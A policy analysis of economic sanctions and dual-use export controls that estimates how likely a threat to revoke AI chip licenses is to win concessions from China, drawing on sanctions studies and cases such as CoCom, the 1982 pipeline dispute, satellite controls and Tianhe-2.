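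They also recommend pairing punishment with rewards. When the stakes are high, any punishment the sender can sustain may be smaller than what the target would lose by complying, but an offer can reduce that loss. The most obvious offer is to lift sanctions already in place. Their example is Libya, which handed over the suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 and later abandoned its programs for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. They add that the sender must also maintain its threat of punishment, or its offers will reward bad behavior. Moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review was this kind of offer, regardless of what Washington got in return.

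Such bargains do not always last. In 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear weapons program in return for two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs and an easing of trade restrictions. The episode scores 9, the lowest score that counts as a success. By the end of 2002, each side was accusing the other of breaking the agreement, and the next phase of the dispute scores 1.

### Why Pape accepts only five successes

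In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 claimed successes among the 115 cases in the 1990 edition. He accepted 5 of them. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target made no meaningful concession in 8, and that 6 were commercial disputes, not sanctions. He could not decide whether the remaining 3 were successes.

Pape counts sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded, the sender threatened or imposed the sanctions before the target changed course, and no more believable explanation exists. Most of the cases he rejects fail the last condition. Nigeria blockaded the breakaway region of Biafra, for example, but Biafra gave up only after two and a half years of war, when 200,000 Nigerian troops had overrun its last strongholds. Sanctions on Rhodesia began in 1965 and did little to its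 economy for ten years. White rule ended in 1979, after guerrillas had gained bases in neighboring Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese arms.

The five successes he keeps are mostly small:

- In 1933, the Soviet Union released the six British prisoners.
- In the mid-1970s, South Korea canceled its purchase of a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel.
- In 1979, Canada dropped a plan to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.
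- In 1987, El Salvador agreed not to free three men convicted of murdering Americans.
- In 1989–90, Nepal gave India a say in its defense policy after India partly closed the border.

Pape also removed 30 of the 115 cases because they were duplicates or involved wartime disruption, trade disputes or embargoes on strategic goods. Sanctions succeeded in 5 of the remaining 85 cases (6%), or 8 (9%) if the 3 undecided cases count as successes.

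Some of his judgments are open to challenge. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to Soviet nuclear threats, but the United States was also blocking Britain's access to emergency credit during a crisis of the pound, which very likely made some difference. Other judgments of his are difficult to dispute, and Hufbauer and colleagues seem to have accepted his view in a few cases. In the third edition, Biafra still scores 12, but three of the 40 claimed successes no longer reach 9: India's absorption of Hyderabad in 1948, French pressure on Tunisia in 1964 and American pressure on Brazil in 1977.

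Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the book, replied in *The Sanctions Glass* (1998) that Pape was testing a claim the book had not made. Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force in winning large concessions, while she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside other measures. They had also reported that sanctions seldom achieve ambitious goals. Her answer is fair and explains most of the gap between 34% and 6%. But Pape's question is more relevant to chip licenses. Nobody proposes to back a revocation with troops, so successes that depended on troops are weak evidence of what a revocation could achieve.

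In *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1998), A. Cooper Drury objected that the book mostly compared success rates one factor at a time, although the factors overlap. Friendly countries trade more with each other, for example, so an apparent effect of friendship might be an effect of trade. When Drury put the factors into a single statistical model, several of the book's recommendations had less support. The third edition includes a model of this kind. Hufbauer and colleagues report that it supports three broad conclusions about what matters: the difficulty of the goal, the target's type of government and its relations with the sender, and the economic damage. The share of the target's trade that goes through the sender was seldom statistically significant.

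Pape disputes even that greater economic damage makes sanctions more likely to work. Among his 85 cases, 8 targets lost at least 4.6% of national product, and 2 of those were arguable successes, compared with 5 of the other 77. But he chose the dividing line that most favored an effect of damage, and raising it to 5.2% would leave no successes in the high-damage group. With so few successes in either group, his data can neither establish an effect of damage nor rule one out.

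### Threats that never became sanctions

Nearly all of these cases are sanctions that were imposed, so they leave out most targets that gave in when threatened and overrepresent those that had already decided to hold out. Researchers call this a selection effect.

Suppose Washington threatens 100 governments with sanctions, and 40 concede at once. It sanctions the other 60, and 12 of those concede later. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 20% (12 of 60), but counting the threats as well gives 52% (52 of 100).

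The bias can also make threats look more effective than they are. Suppose there were another 100 disputes in which Washington made no threat because it expected a refusal, and that only 5 of those governments would have conceded. If Washington had made threats in all 200 disputes, 57 would have succeeded, or under 29%. So 52% is the success rate only for the threats Washington chose to make. A government considering a threat in a dispute where it would normally make none should expect a success rate closer to 5%.

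Hufbauer and colleagues did include 11 threats that the sender never carried out, nine of which succeeded. Excluding all 11 lowers the success rate from 34% to 32% across the remaining 193 observations. They describe the nine successes as easy victories over targets that were probably inclined to change course anyway. The list supports that reading, since only two of the 11 targets were antagonists. One was East Germany, which built the Berlin Wall regardless. The other was North Korea in the 1994 agreement, where the United States had also made a show of force.

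Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* looked for this effect in American disputes over issues such as trade, labor standards and the environment. Many ended at the threat stage, and these produced larger concessions than those that went on to sanctions. This is good evidence that counts of imposed sanctions miss a great deal, but weaker evidence about China, because most such disputes pose little risk to the target's national security and involve countries that expect to keep trading peacefully with the United States.

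The largest collection of threats is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions database, built by T. Clifton Morgan and colleagues, which covers more than 1,400 threats and sanctions from 1945 to 2005. The New York Times (2022) reported that the success rate is higher when threats are counted along with imposed sanctions. Part of the difference reflects easier demands, because the database includes many trade disputes that Pape would exclude. Morgan also told the newspaper that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible, even if the sanctions fail. On that view, a revocation that won nothing from Beijing could still help Washington in its next dispute. It would also increase the fear that drives buyers toward substitutes.

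None of these databases would capture the least visible successes. If a Chinese cloud company turned away a military customer because it feared losing its license, there would probably be no public threat or sanction, and perhaps no record outside the company.

### Newer data, and rates from 30% to 50%

The Global Sanctions Data Base is now the largest collection of imposed sanctions. Its latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). The database sorts outcomes into total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure and ongoing. It doesn't record threats, so the selection problem remains.

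Published summaries of these data give different success rates. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation (2022), which funds research on violence, put the rate at about 30%. EXEL Magazine, published by Drexel University, where two of the database's creators work, gave 30% to 50%. *Effectiveness of Economic Sanctions*, from the Dublin think tank IIEA, cited an analysis of sanctions from 1950 to 2022 that found a 42% success rate.

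Choosing which cases count as successes and which to include in the total can easily produce differences of this size. Suppose that, in an invented set of 100 cases, 20 are total successes, 10 are partial successes, 10 are settlements, 20 are failures and 40 are still ongoing. If partial successes count, the success rate is 30% of all cases but 50% of finished ones. Counting settlements too would raise the second figure to 67%. Because 40 of the cases have no result yet, no formula is obviously right. A rate given without its formula is therefore of little use in judging whether a particular threat will work.

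IIEA also reported that the share of successes rose until the mid-1990s and then dropped significantly. Governments may have become worse at sanctions, or targets better at evading them, but the goals have also changed. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, found that changing a specific policy was the stated aim in over 60% of cases in the 1950s but less than 10% by the 2020s. Defending human rights is now by far the most common aim. A government that stops repressing its opponents may risk its own survival, so recent sanctions may fail more often because they ask for more.

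Economists have better evidence on how sanctions affect trade. Yalcin and colleagues estimated that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with countries that did not. Over the same period, trading with Russia became substantially cheaper for China, India and Turkey. Yalcin and colleagues consider it possible that these gains fully offset Russia's losses. Advanced chips would be harder to replace this way because few companies can make them.

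According to Felbermayr and colleagues, experts now agree more than they once did that sanctions can damage a country's economy without making its government comply. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to expect sanctions to force a withdrawal within a year, while many political scientists doubted it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, scholars almost universally expected serious economic effects but no Russian withdrawal.

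### Whether smart sanctions do better

A chip license resembles a smart, or targeted, sanction, which is aimed at particular people, companies or goods rather than a whole economy. Governments turned to such measures after the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship among ordinary people. Felbermayr and colleagues report that in 2023 about 80% of country pairs under sanctions faced only measures such as travel bans, asset freezes and arms embargoes, with no restriction on ordinary trade.

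The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of scholars led by Thomas Biersteker and Sue Eckert, studied the targeted sanctions the United Nations has imposed since the early 1990s. It divided them into more than 60 episodes, starting a new one whenever the measures or their aims changed significantly. It judged each episode against three purposes: coercing the target to change its behavior, constraining the target so that it is harder for it to do what it wants, and signaling that its conduct is unacceptable. An episode counted as effective for a purpose if that purpose was largely achieved and the UN sanctions had contributed meaningfully. *Targeted Sanctions* (2016) reports that the sanctions were effective at coercing about 10% of the time, and at constraining and signaling a little over a quarter of the time each.

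Scoring each purpose separately is better than giving a single score, because the same measure can fail to persuade a target and still weaken it. The separation also matches the difference between bargaining and denial in chip policy. The absolute rates are harder to apply to chip controls. Many of the UN's targets were armed groups or governments in poor countries at war, with little ability to make their own substitutes, whereas China can build chip factories. The UN could also call on every member state to enforce its measures, while only the United States and some of its allies restrict China's access to chips.

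Hufbauer and colleagues doubt that smart sanctions coerce their targets very often and conclude that these measures work better as signals. They found only 20 twentieth-century cases of smart sanctions used outside a comprehensive embargo, almost always together with selective export restrictions or cuts in aid. To hit the right people, a sender has to know in detail who owns what and act before the assets move. Before September 11, 2001, for example, the United States had frozen only $301,146 belonging to the terrorist organizations on its lists.

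Their account of arms embargoes is more useful for chips, because chip controls also deny a particular product. High profits attract smugglers, and an embargo that applies equally to both sides can favor the one that already has stocks. When the UN barred arms sales to the whole of the former Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, Bosnian Serb forces could draw on Serbian stockpiles, while the Bosnian government they were fighting had no comparable source. Revoking chip licenses would likewise hurt a new Chinese laboratory more than a large company that had already filled its data centers.

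Threatening a company can sometimes work when threatening its government does not. In 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern because of its North Korean accounts. Chinese authorities feared that their banks would lose access to the American financial system, and the accounts, which held about $25 million, were frozen. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 but shut down its main reactor in 2007, after the money was released. Hufbauer and colleagues think the freeze did more than the UN's ban on selling luxury goods to North Korea, though they were writing in 2007 and could not know whether the shutdown would last. The freeze worked through a third party that had much more to lose than North Korea did. A foundry or cloud company outside China that serves Chinese laboratories could be in a similar position.

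Drezner's *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (2011) reviewed the research on targeted sanctions, which had become popular. He concluded that they had solved several political problems for the governments using them, mainly by reducing harm to civilians and the resulting criticism. But he found no systematic evidence that they won more concessions than broader sanctions.

Studies of individual companies have since shown that targeted sanctions can harm the companies they target. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) compared Russian companies under Western sanctions after 2014 with similar companies that were not. The sanctioned companies lost revenue, assets and employees relative to the others. But those of strategic importance to the Russian state fared better than the other sanctioned companies, which suggests that the government was protecting them. China would have the same reason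 to protect its leading AI laboratories, and more money to do so.

Export controls also hurt the sender's own companies. Crosignani, Han and colleagues, in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls. The suppliers lost those customers without quickly finding others, and their combined market value fell by about $130 billion. Such losses matter in bargaining because a threat becomes less believable as the cost of carrying it out rises.

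### Which past cases resemble a chip license

A base rate helps only if the cases behind it resemble the one at hand, and which cases a chip license resembles depends on how Washington uses it. Pape defines a sanction as economic pain meant to make a government change its political behavior. Threatening to stop H200 shipments unless Beijing accepted limits on dangerous AI research would be a sanction. Making the same threat to get better trade terms would be what he calls a trade war. Withholding chips to slow the Chinese military, whatever Beijing does, would be a strategic embargo, which Pape does not count as a sanction because the target cannot end it by complying.

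34% is much too high a starting estimate for the chance of winning a political concession. Most of the successes behind that figure involved friendly or neutral targets, or wars. The sender's economy was also more than ten times the size of the target's in 80% of all observations, whereas the American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Hostility mattered more than size, which made little difference on its own within the range that Hufbauer and colleagues studied. They warn senders not to expect sanctions to work as well against "very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic".

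The closest cases in their tables are the 12 observations in which the United States, alone or with allies, acted against the Soviet Union or China. None reached the threshold of 9. Two scored 8, and in those the United States got what it wanted but sanctions contributed little. Twelve failures don't show that success is impossible, because if each attempt had an independent 10% chance, all 12 would still fail 28% of the time. If each had a 34% chance, all 12 would fail less than 1% of the time.

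Pape's 6%, the 10% for coercion by UN sanctions and the 19% for antagonistic targets are all low, although the studies share some cases and so aren't fully independent. About one in ten is a reasonable starting estimate for how often a threat to revoke chip licenses would win a significant political concession from Beijing. I would raise it for a concession that mattered little to Beijing, or if China were unusually dependent on American chips. I would lower it if Washington had already lost its credibility, or if China were close to making good chips of its own.

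These rates don't apply to a bargain over tariffs or rare-earth exports. Pape excludes trade disputes, where he accepts that economic pressure can be useful, and the data on threats suggest that it works more often there. A country that concedes on trade can also expect something in return, and it gives up less that it would need in a later conflict.

There is also no good estimate of how often Chinese companies will obey the conditions in their licenses. The nearest comparison is modest demands on targets that want to keep the relationship, which succeeded about half the time, but those demands were made of governments. A cloud company that wants more chips has a strong motive to appear compliant, and the seller has to find out whether it really is. The databases don't cover selling chips to keep a buyer dependent, because they record attempts to change behavior by withholding something.

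None of these comparisons can be made unless Washington has said what it wants. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in a paper for Chatham House, argue that governments need a way to measure whether sanctions meet a small number of clear objectives, and what unintended consequences they have. For chip licenses, a government would have to decide whether its goal is concessions or denial before the results come in, so that it can't later adopt whichever goal it happened to reach.

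A score built around concessions can mislead when the goal is denial. Economic measures alone failed in all three cases where the target was an antagonist's military potential, but three cases are too few to support a rate. The larger problem is that the scores leave out the value of delay. Hufbauer and colleagues give all six of their observations on the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programs a score of 4 or less, because both countries got the bomb. Yet they conclude that Western refusal to sell key parts and technology slowed such programs substantially, adding years. A government that wanted only those extra years would have reason to call the policy a success.

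## Comparing with past controls on dual-use technology

Governments have often restricted dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Four cases involving the Soviet Union or China help explain why some restrictions delay a country longer than others. Hufbauer and colleagues count the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc as a failure, but their score leaves out how many years behind the embargo kept the Soviet Union and how much it cost Western companies.

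### CoCom and the Soviet lag in computing

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the Soviet bloc's military. It lasted until 1994. By the early 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*, it included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain. Its members agreed on lists of restricted goods without a treaty, and each enforced the lists through its own laws.

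American aid at first helped persuade the allies to restrict trade with the East. Military and economic aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, but it fell steeply after 1955, while Western Europe's trade with the East grew. Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment*, traces how CoCom's members nevertheless cooperated on high technology. They never agreed on how much to restrict. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, ranks East-West trade among the most divisive issues in the alliance, with American officials generally favoring broader restrictions than their allies did. A paper for the National Academies dates the dispute between Washington and West Germany almost to CoCom's founding.

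The controls worked best on computers. Until the mid-1980s, American companies needed a license to sell nearly any computer to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, found few cases of restricted countries covertly acquiring Western high-performance computers during the Cold War, and called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations".

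The Soviet Union built its own computers, but from the early 1970s its main series of large machines copied IBM's System/360, a design from the previous decade, so Soviet engineers stayed behind. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, cites observers who put Russia 3 to 10 years behind the West in developing computers.

CoCom probably accounts for only part of that lag. GAO also mentions economic problems and a lack of customers, and its estimate dates from four years after CoCom closed, when Russian engineers were already using American microprocessors. The Soviet Union also trailed the West in cars and many other goods that CoCom did not restrict. With free access to Western computers, it would probably still have lagged in making them, but it would have lagged much less in owning them, which is enough for designing missiles.

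Washington also tried to use computer sales as leverage. The Ford administration let Control Data, an American manufacturer, sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries. Goodman and colleagues recount that the Carter and Reagan administrations then canceled several high-end sales in response to Soviet human rights policies and the invasion of Afghanistan. The cancellations kept some computers out of Soviet hands but won no visible concession, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989.

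American exporters bore much of the cost. *Export Controls: Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate that controls cost them $9.3 billion a year. It argues that the cumulative cost is much higher, because controls fall hardest on the newest products, where American companies have their biggest advantage. The $9.3 billion estimate covers the whole control system, not just lost Soviet orders.

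### The pipeline the allies refused to stop

In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law, and President Reagan stopped issuing licenses for American oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The equipment included General Electric rotors for the turbines that would pump Siberian gas through a new pipeline to Western Europe. Reagan wanted to punish Moscow for its part in the Polish crackdown. Officials in Washington also disliked the pipeline because it would earn the Soviet Union hard currency and make Western Europe depend on Soviet gas.

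European companies could build the turbines too, partly with General Electric's technology. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licenses, even where they had already signed contracts. The British and French governments ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and West Germany and Italy backed theirs. The Reagan administration then cut several of these companies off from American oil and gas technology. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November, and deliveries of Siberian gas under the new contracts began in 1984.

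The 1982 U.S. controls delayed the Soviet gas pipeline only slightly, if at all. Caterpillar, an American manufacturer, lost Soviet orders for pipe-laying machines to Komatsu of Japan. The dispute shows how little a seller can revoke once the technology is in the hands of foreign companies whose governments oppose the controls. Withdrawing a license for rotor designs could not remove the designs from French factories, much as revoking a chip license does not remove chips from a data center.

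### Why the limits on computers kept rising

CoCom's computer controls worked because there were few powerful machines and few companies sold them. That changed with personal computers, which manufacturers around the world were making by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses for models such as the IBM PC-XT, but it kept controls on the fastest machines, which could help an adversary design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. Japan, the other main producer of those machines, had agreed in 1984 to control exports of them jointly with the United States.

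From 1991 the two governments measured a computer's performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a forerunner of TPP. They raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 Mtops in 1991 to 1,500 Mtops in February 1994, doubling it about every eleven months. In January 1996 the Clinton administration allowed civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to have machines of up to 7,000 Mtops without a license, while military buyers there needed one for machines of 2,000 Mtops or more. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, so an office computer could exceed the 1996 civilian limit.

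Faster ordinary microprocessors were the main reason computers kept outgrowing export limits. A company's graphics workstations could become fast enough to be controlled as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to lift the limit because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Buyers could also get past the limit by adding processors to a machine after delivery or linking many small machines into a cluster. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not part of the main panel's findings, had already argued that advances in computing had made fixed limits obsolete.

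Goodman and colleagues tried to replace bargaining over the limit with a method. They argued that controls make sense only if some important military problems require high-performance computers, some hostile countries can work on those problems, and governments can control the machines. These premises set a lower and an upper bound on the limit. The lower bound is the performance of the best computer that governments can't realistically keep from spreading, and the upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding of the remaining military uses. A sensible limit lies between the two. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit makes sense for those uses.

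In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. One group of military uses began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000, so a limit could still be set above the lower bound and below both groups. They expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would put the first group beyond control, and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put the second beyond control too. They recommended reviewing the limit at least every twelve months.

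The lower bound depends on judging when a computer becomes uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues considered its power, its size, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many units had been sold, who sold them, and the price of the cheapest version. They reasoned that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after its launch, because by then buyers are replacing the first units and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go.

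GAO found this unconvincing, objecting that the study offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and never calculated what controlling them would cost. Estimates of the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult, for example, ranged from 200 to several thousand. Administration officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops when the study's lower bound was more than twice that.

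GAO preferred to test for foreign availability, as defined in the Export Administration Act, which then governed such exports. Under the act, a product is available if a restricted country can get it from outside the United States, without restriction, in sufficient quantity and quality to make the American controls pointless. By that test, the controls still made sense in 1998. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and two of their three Japanese competitors said they had sold no such machines to countries like China and Russia. Japan and Germany also restricted exports above 2,000 Mtops. China's own computers ran at about 2,500 Mtops and India's at about 2,000, although China had announced one at 13,000.

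The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a Cold War concept and that what mattered was whether a machine was available anywhere in the world. The two tests can produce opposite results. If only American companies make a workstation but thousands of resellers handle it, no foreign company supplies it, yet a determined buyer can get one. A control on chips has to pass both GAO's test, which shows whether a rival seller will supply the buyer instead, and Goodman and colleagues' test, which shows whether the seller's own goods will reach the buyer despite the control.

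Soon after the 1996 change, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine. In the 21 months from January 1996, American companies also exported 77 high-performance computers to China without individual licenses. Officials could do little to check how buyers used them. Inspectors could confirm a computer's location but not what it was calculating, and China did not agree to inspections until June 1998.

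Nobody seems to have measured how long these controls delayed any military program. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that such computers would help China's nuclear program more than other countries' programs, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. That suggests that denying China the computers had some value, but it doesn't show how long the delay was. American manufacturers complained of lost sales, though GAO's findings suggest that foreign competitors had taken few of those sales.

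Like the earlier controls, the January 2026 rule uses a fixed limit, a TPP of 21,000. It also restricts memory bandwidth, which avoids one fault that Goodman and colleagues found in Mtops, a measure that ignored how fast computers exchange data.

### Satellites without American parts

Foreign companies had little incentive to design American technology out of computers while American companies dominated the market. The satellite industry gave them one.

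American companies wanted to launch satellites on cheap Chinese rockets, and the law allowed it from 1988. After the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, Congress prohibited such launches unless the president declared each one to be in the national interest. These waivers resembled revocable licenses. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, counts nine satellites that China launched while the State Department controlled them as weapons. The satellites were guarded until liftoff. Washington could also bargain with satellite exports. In October 1994 it lifted missile-technology sanctions that had been holding up those exports, and Beijing promised not to export missiles above a certain range and payload. American officials later concluded that Chinese entities had continued to help Pakistan's missile program, so the concession was only partial.

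In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's more lenient export rules. Chinese rockets had failed while carrying satellites built by two American companies, Hughes and Loral, whose engineers allegedly helped find the causes. Critics feared that their advice would also improve China's ballistic missiles, and both companies paid large fines. In 1998 Congress put satellites back on the munitions list, under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to keep rocket and satellite technology from China. The change also slowed sales to friendly countries, because American companies now needed an arms license to sell a communications satellite or share technical data about it.

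European manufacturers saw an opportunity, and in 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began to market "ITAR-free" satellites, which supposedly contained no American parts that needed a license. A Chinese rocket launched one in April 2005. Via Satellite (2008), a trade magazine, reported that Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, was building another, Palapa-D, so that a Chinese Long March rocket could launch it.

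Figures on the American loss vary a great deal:

- Via Satellite (2000) published an industry estimate that the American share of new contracts for commercial geostationary satellites fell from 75% in 1995–1999 to 38% in the first seven months of 2000.
- The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) gave an industry association's figure of 45% for the end of that year.
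- In 2007 the Air Force Research Laboratory and BIS found that the American share of manufacturing revenue had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.
- Companies in the same official survey blamed licensing problems for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 17% of their foreign sales.
- BIS estimated in 2014 that controls had cost between $988 million and $2 billion in foreign sales from 2009 to 2012.

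The industry's own estimate is higher. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated that manufacturers lost $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space War's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $1.9 billion a year, roughly three times the yearly loss in the 2007 survey.

Hoffner argues that ITAR is usually blamed for too much. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its old level, and by 2013 it had reached a record 69%, although satellites were still on the munitions list. Because the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order, the high share in 1996–1998 came mostly from satellites ordered under ITAR, before the rules loosened. The collapse of the telecommunications boom after 2000 also hurt American companies.

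The Space Review reports that Alcatel's market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and treats the company as the main beneficiary of the American rules. But the first ITAR-free satellite didn't launch until 2005, so if market share measures revenue counted in the launch year, such satellites can't explain the rise. State Department investigators also found that Thales's most successful ITAR-free model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers had failed to get licenses. Thales had abandoned the line by 2013.

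Hoffner's case is strong on revenue but weaker on orders. Contracts respond to a new rule at once, and the American share of them dropped in the first full year under ITAR. But customers order only a few dozen large satellites a year, so a few decisions can change the share substantially. The controls seem to have cost American companies some sales for several years and given European competitors a selling point, without permanently shifting the industry.

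The controls also kept American satellites off Chinese rockets. When Washington returned licensing of commercial satellites to the Commerce Department in 2014, it kept the ban on selling them to China. Nobody has shown how much this slowed China's space program, which launched its first navigation satellite in 2000. Hoffner lists the question as a subject for further research.

### Tianhe-2 and the chips that replaced Intel's

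Of these precedents, the refusal of a license to export chips to China's supercomputer builders is the most similar to an AI chip control. In June 2013, China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university, had built it with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel Xeon Phi accelerators, which do bulk arithmetic much as AI chips do. Its peak speed was 54.9 petaflops (54.9 thousand trillion calculations a second).

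Qian (2016), a leader of China's national supercomputing program, reports in *China's HPC development in the next 5 years* that Chinese officials approved a second phase in July 2014 that would use Intel's next accelerator. A month later the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship the chips for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied and was refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) then required a license to supply NUDT and three supercomputing centers with anything under the bureau's control. The bureau believed that NUDT's computers were being used for "nuclear explosive activities", which a deputy chief designer of Tianhe denied. The bureau formally promised to review license applications case by case, the standard that now applies to the H200.

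In June 2016 a second Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with Chinese processors. It ran the standard speed test at 93 petaflops, nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2. The dates suggest that Washington's refusal did not produce the Chinese chip, even though the machine took first place after the refusal.

Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, concluded that the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's schedule. Its processor, the SW26010, belongs to the ShenWei family, and an earlier ShenWei chip had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Qian lists both Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight under a single national project for 2011 to 2016. The builders delivered TaihuLight in April 2016, only 20 months after the notice to Intel, which is very little time to design a 260-core processor, manufacture almost 41,000 of them and assemble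 the machine. Scientific Computing World, a trade magazine, described the project as under way in 2015.

The 2015 additions to the Entity List named neither the Wuxi center that houses the TaihuLight supercomputer nor the makers of its chips. If American pressure alone had moved Chinese engineers to domestic processors, the Wuxi project would have had less reason to switch than NUDT did, yet it switched first. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list a Wuxi institute that had helped develop such machines until *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), and it added the center and the chip's designer in a later rule (BIS 2021).

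The refusal did change Tianhe-2. Qian told a conference in December 2016 that the embargo had forced a new plan, and that the upgrade would have to use NUDT's own chips and would slip to 2017. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) reports that NUDT kept the Intel Xeon processors but replaced the old Intel accelerators with a Chinese one, the Matrix-2000, which was more than twice as fast. Feldman had expected the Intel upgrade to be running well before June 2016, and NUDT presented the replacement in September 2017, so the refusal delayed the upgrade by more than a year.

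NUDT could do this because it already had experience designing supercomputer hardware. Tianhe-2 contained 4,096 processors and a network that NUDT had designed. An earlier episode suggests that NUDT would have kept using Intel chips if it could. Chinese planners had meant to put a domestic processor, Loongson, in a supercomputer called Dawning 6000, but the finished machine used Intel and Nvidia chips, which were then on sale.

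Even successful replacements for American chips had drawbacks. The SW26010 could do about as many calculations a second as Intel's new accelerator, but it read its memory at 136 gigabytes a second, against about 490 for Intel's chip. On a second benchmark, which depends more on memory, the machine reached only 0.3% of its peak speed. Dongarra reports in *International HPC Activities* that programmers also had to rewrite software for the chip. One climate program grew from 20,000 lines of code to 100,000, and the work took ten people.

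The refusal may have mattered more for what China planned next. Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the world supercomputer ranking, described the Chinese attitude after 2015 as "Anything but from the US" and reported that China's next generation of supercomputers would use no American chips. Qian's slides list self-reliance among the reasons for the new national program and describe it as "a lesson learnt from the recent embargo regulation". Chinese officials began the strategic studies for that program in 2014 and approved it at the end of 2015, so the embargo came while they were still deciding. It probably strengthened an existing preference. A later machine, Tianhe Xingyi, used a domestic processor and doubled Tianhe-2's performance, according to The Next Platform.

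At first, Intel lost little beyond the upgrade. Dongarra also shows American companies almost vanishing from the list of China's hundred fastest computers between 2013 and 2015. Lenovo, a Chinese company, bought IBM's standard server business in 2014, which would have moved many machines from an American name to a Chinese one, so the drop may not reflect a boycott. Managers at two Chinese manufacturers, Sugon and Inspur, told Scientific Computing World in 2015 that they expected no quick move to domestic processors in ordinary servers.

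### Which conditions hold for AI chips

The table compares the cases on three conditions that seem to have affected how long a control delayed its target. The pipeline case has its own row because it went so differently from CoCom's computer controls.

| Control | Allied cooperation | Speed of technical change | Target's existing capacity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom on computers | Mostly strong | Manageable until the 1980s | Weak; copied IBM designs | Probably years, partly for other reasons |
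| Pipeline equipment, 1982 | None | Slow | Some; Europe supplied the rest | Little or none |
| High-performance computers, 1990s | Strong, from Japan especially | Very fast | Weak | Not measured; the market soon overtook the limits |
| Satellites after 1998 | Weak | Slow | Growing | Not measured |
| Intel chips for Tianhe-2 | Hardly needed; Intel was the supplier | Fast | Strong for a single machine | Over a year |

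Allies mostly cooperate on AI chip controls. Factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's best products, and the Netherlands and Japan, which supply much of the world's chipmaking equipment, have restricted their own exports to China since 2023. European companies sold turbines in 1982, but none sells an equivalent of the H200 now, so a control on such chips still has a purpose under GAO's test of foreign availability. Goodman and colleagues' test of controllability is harder to pass, because buyers can smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

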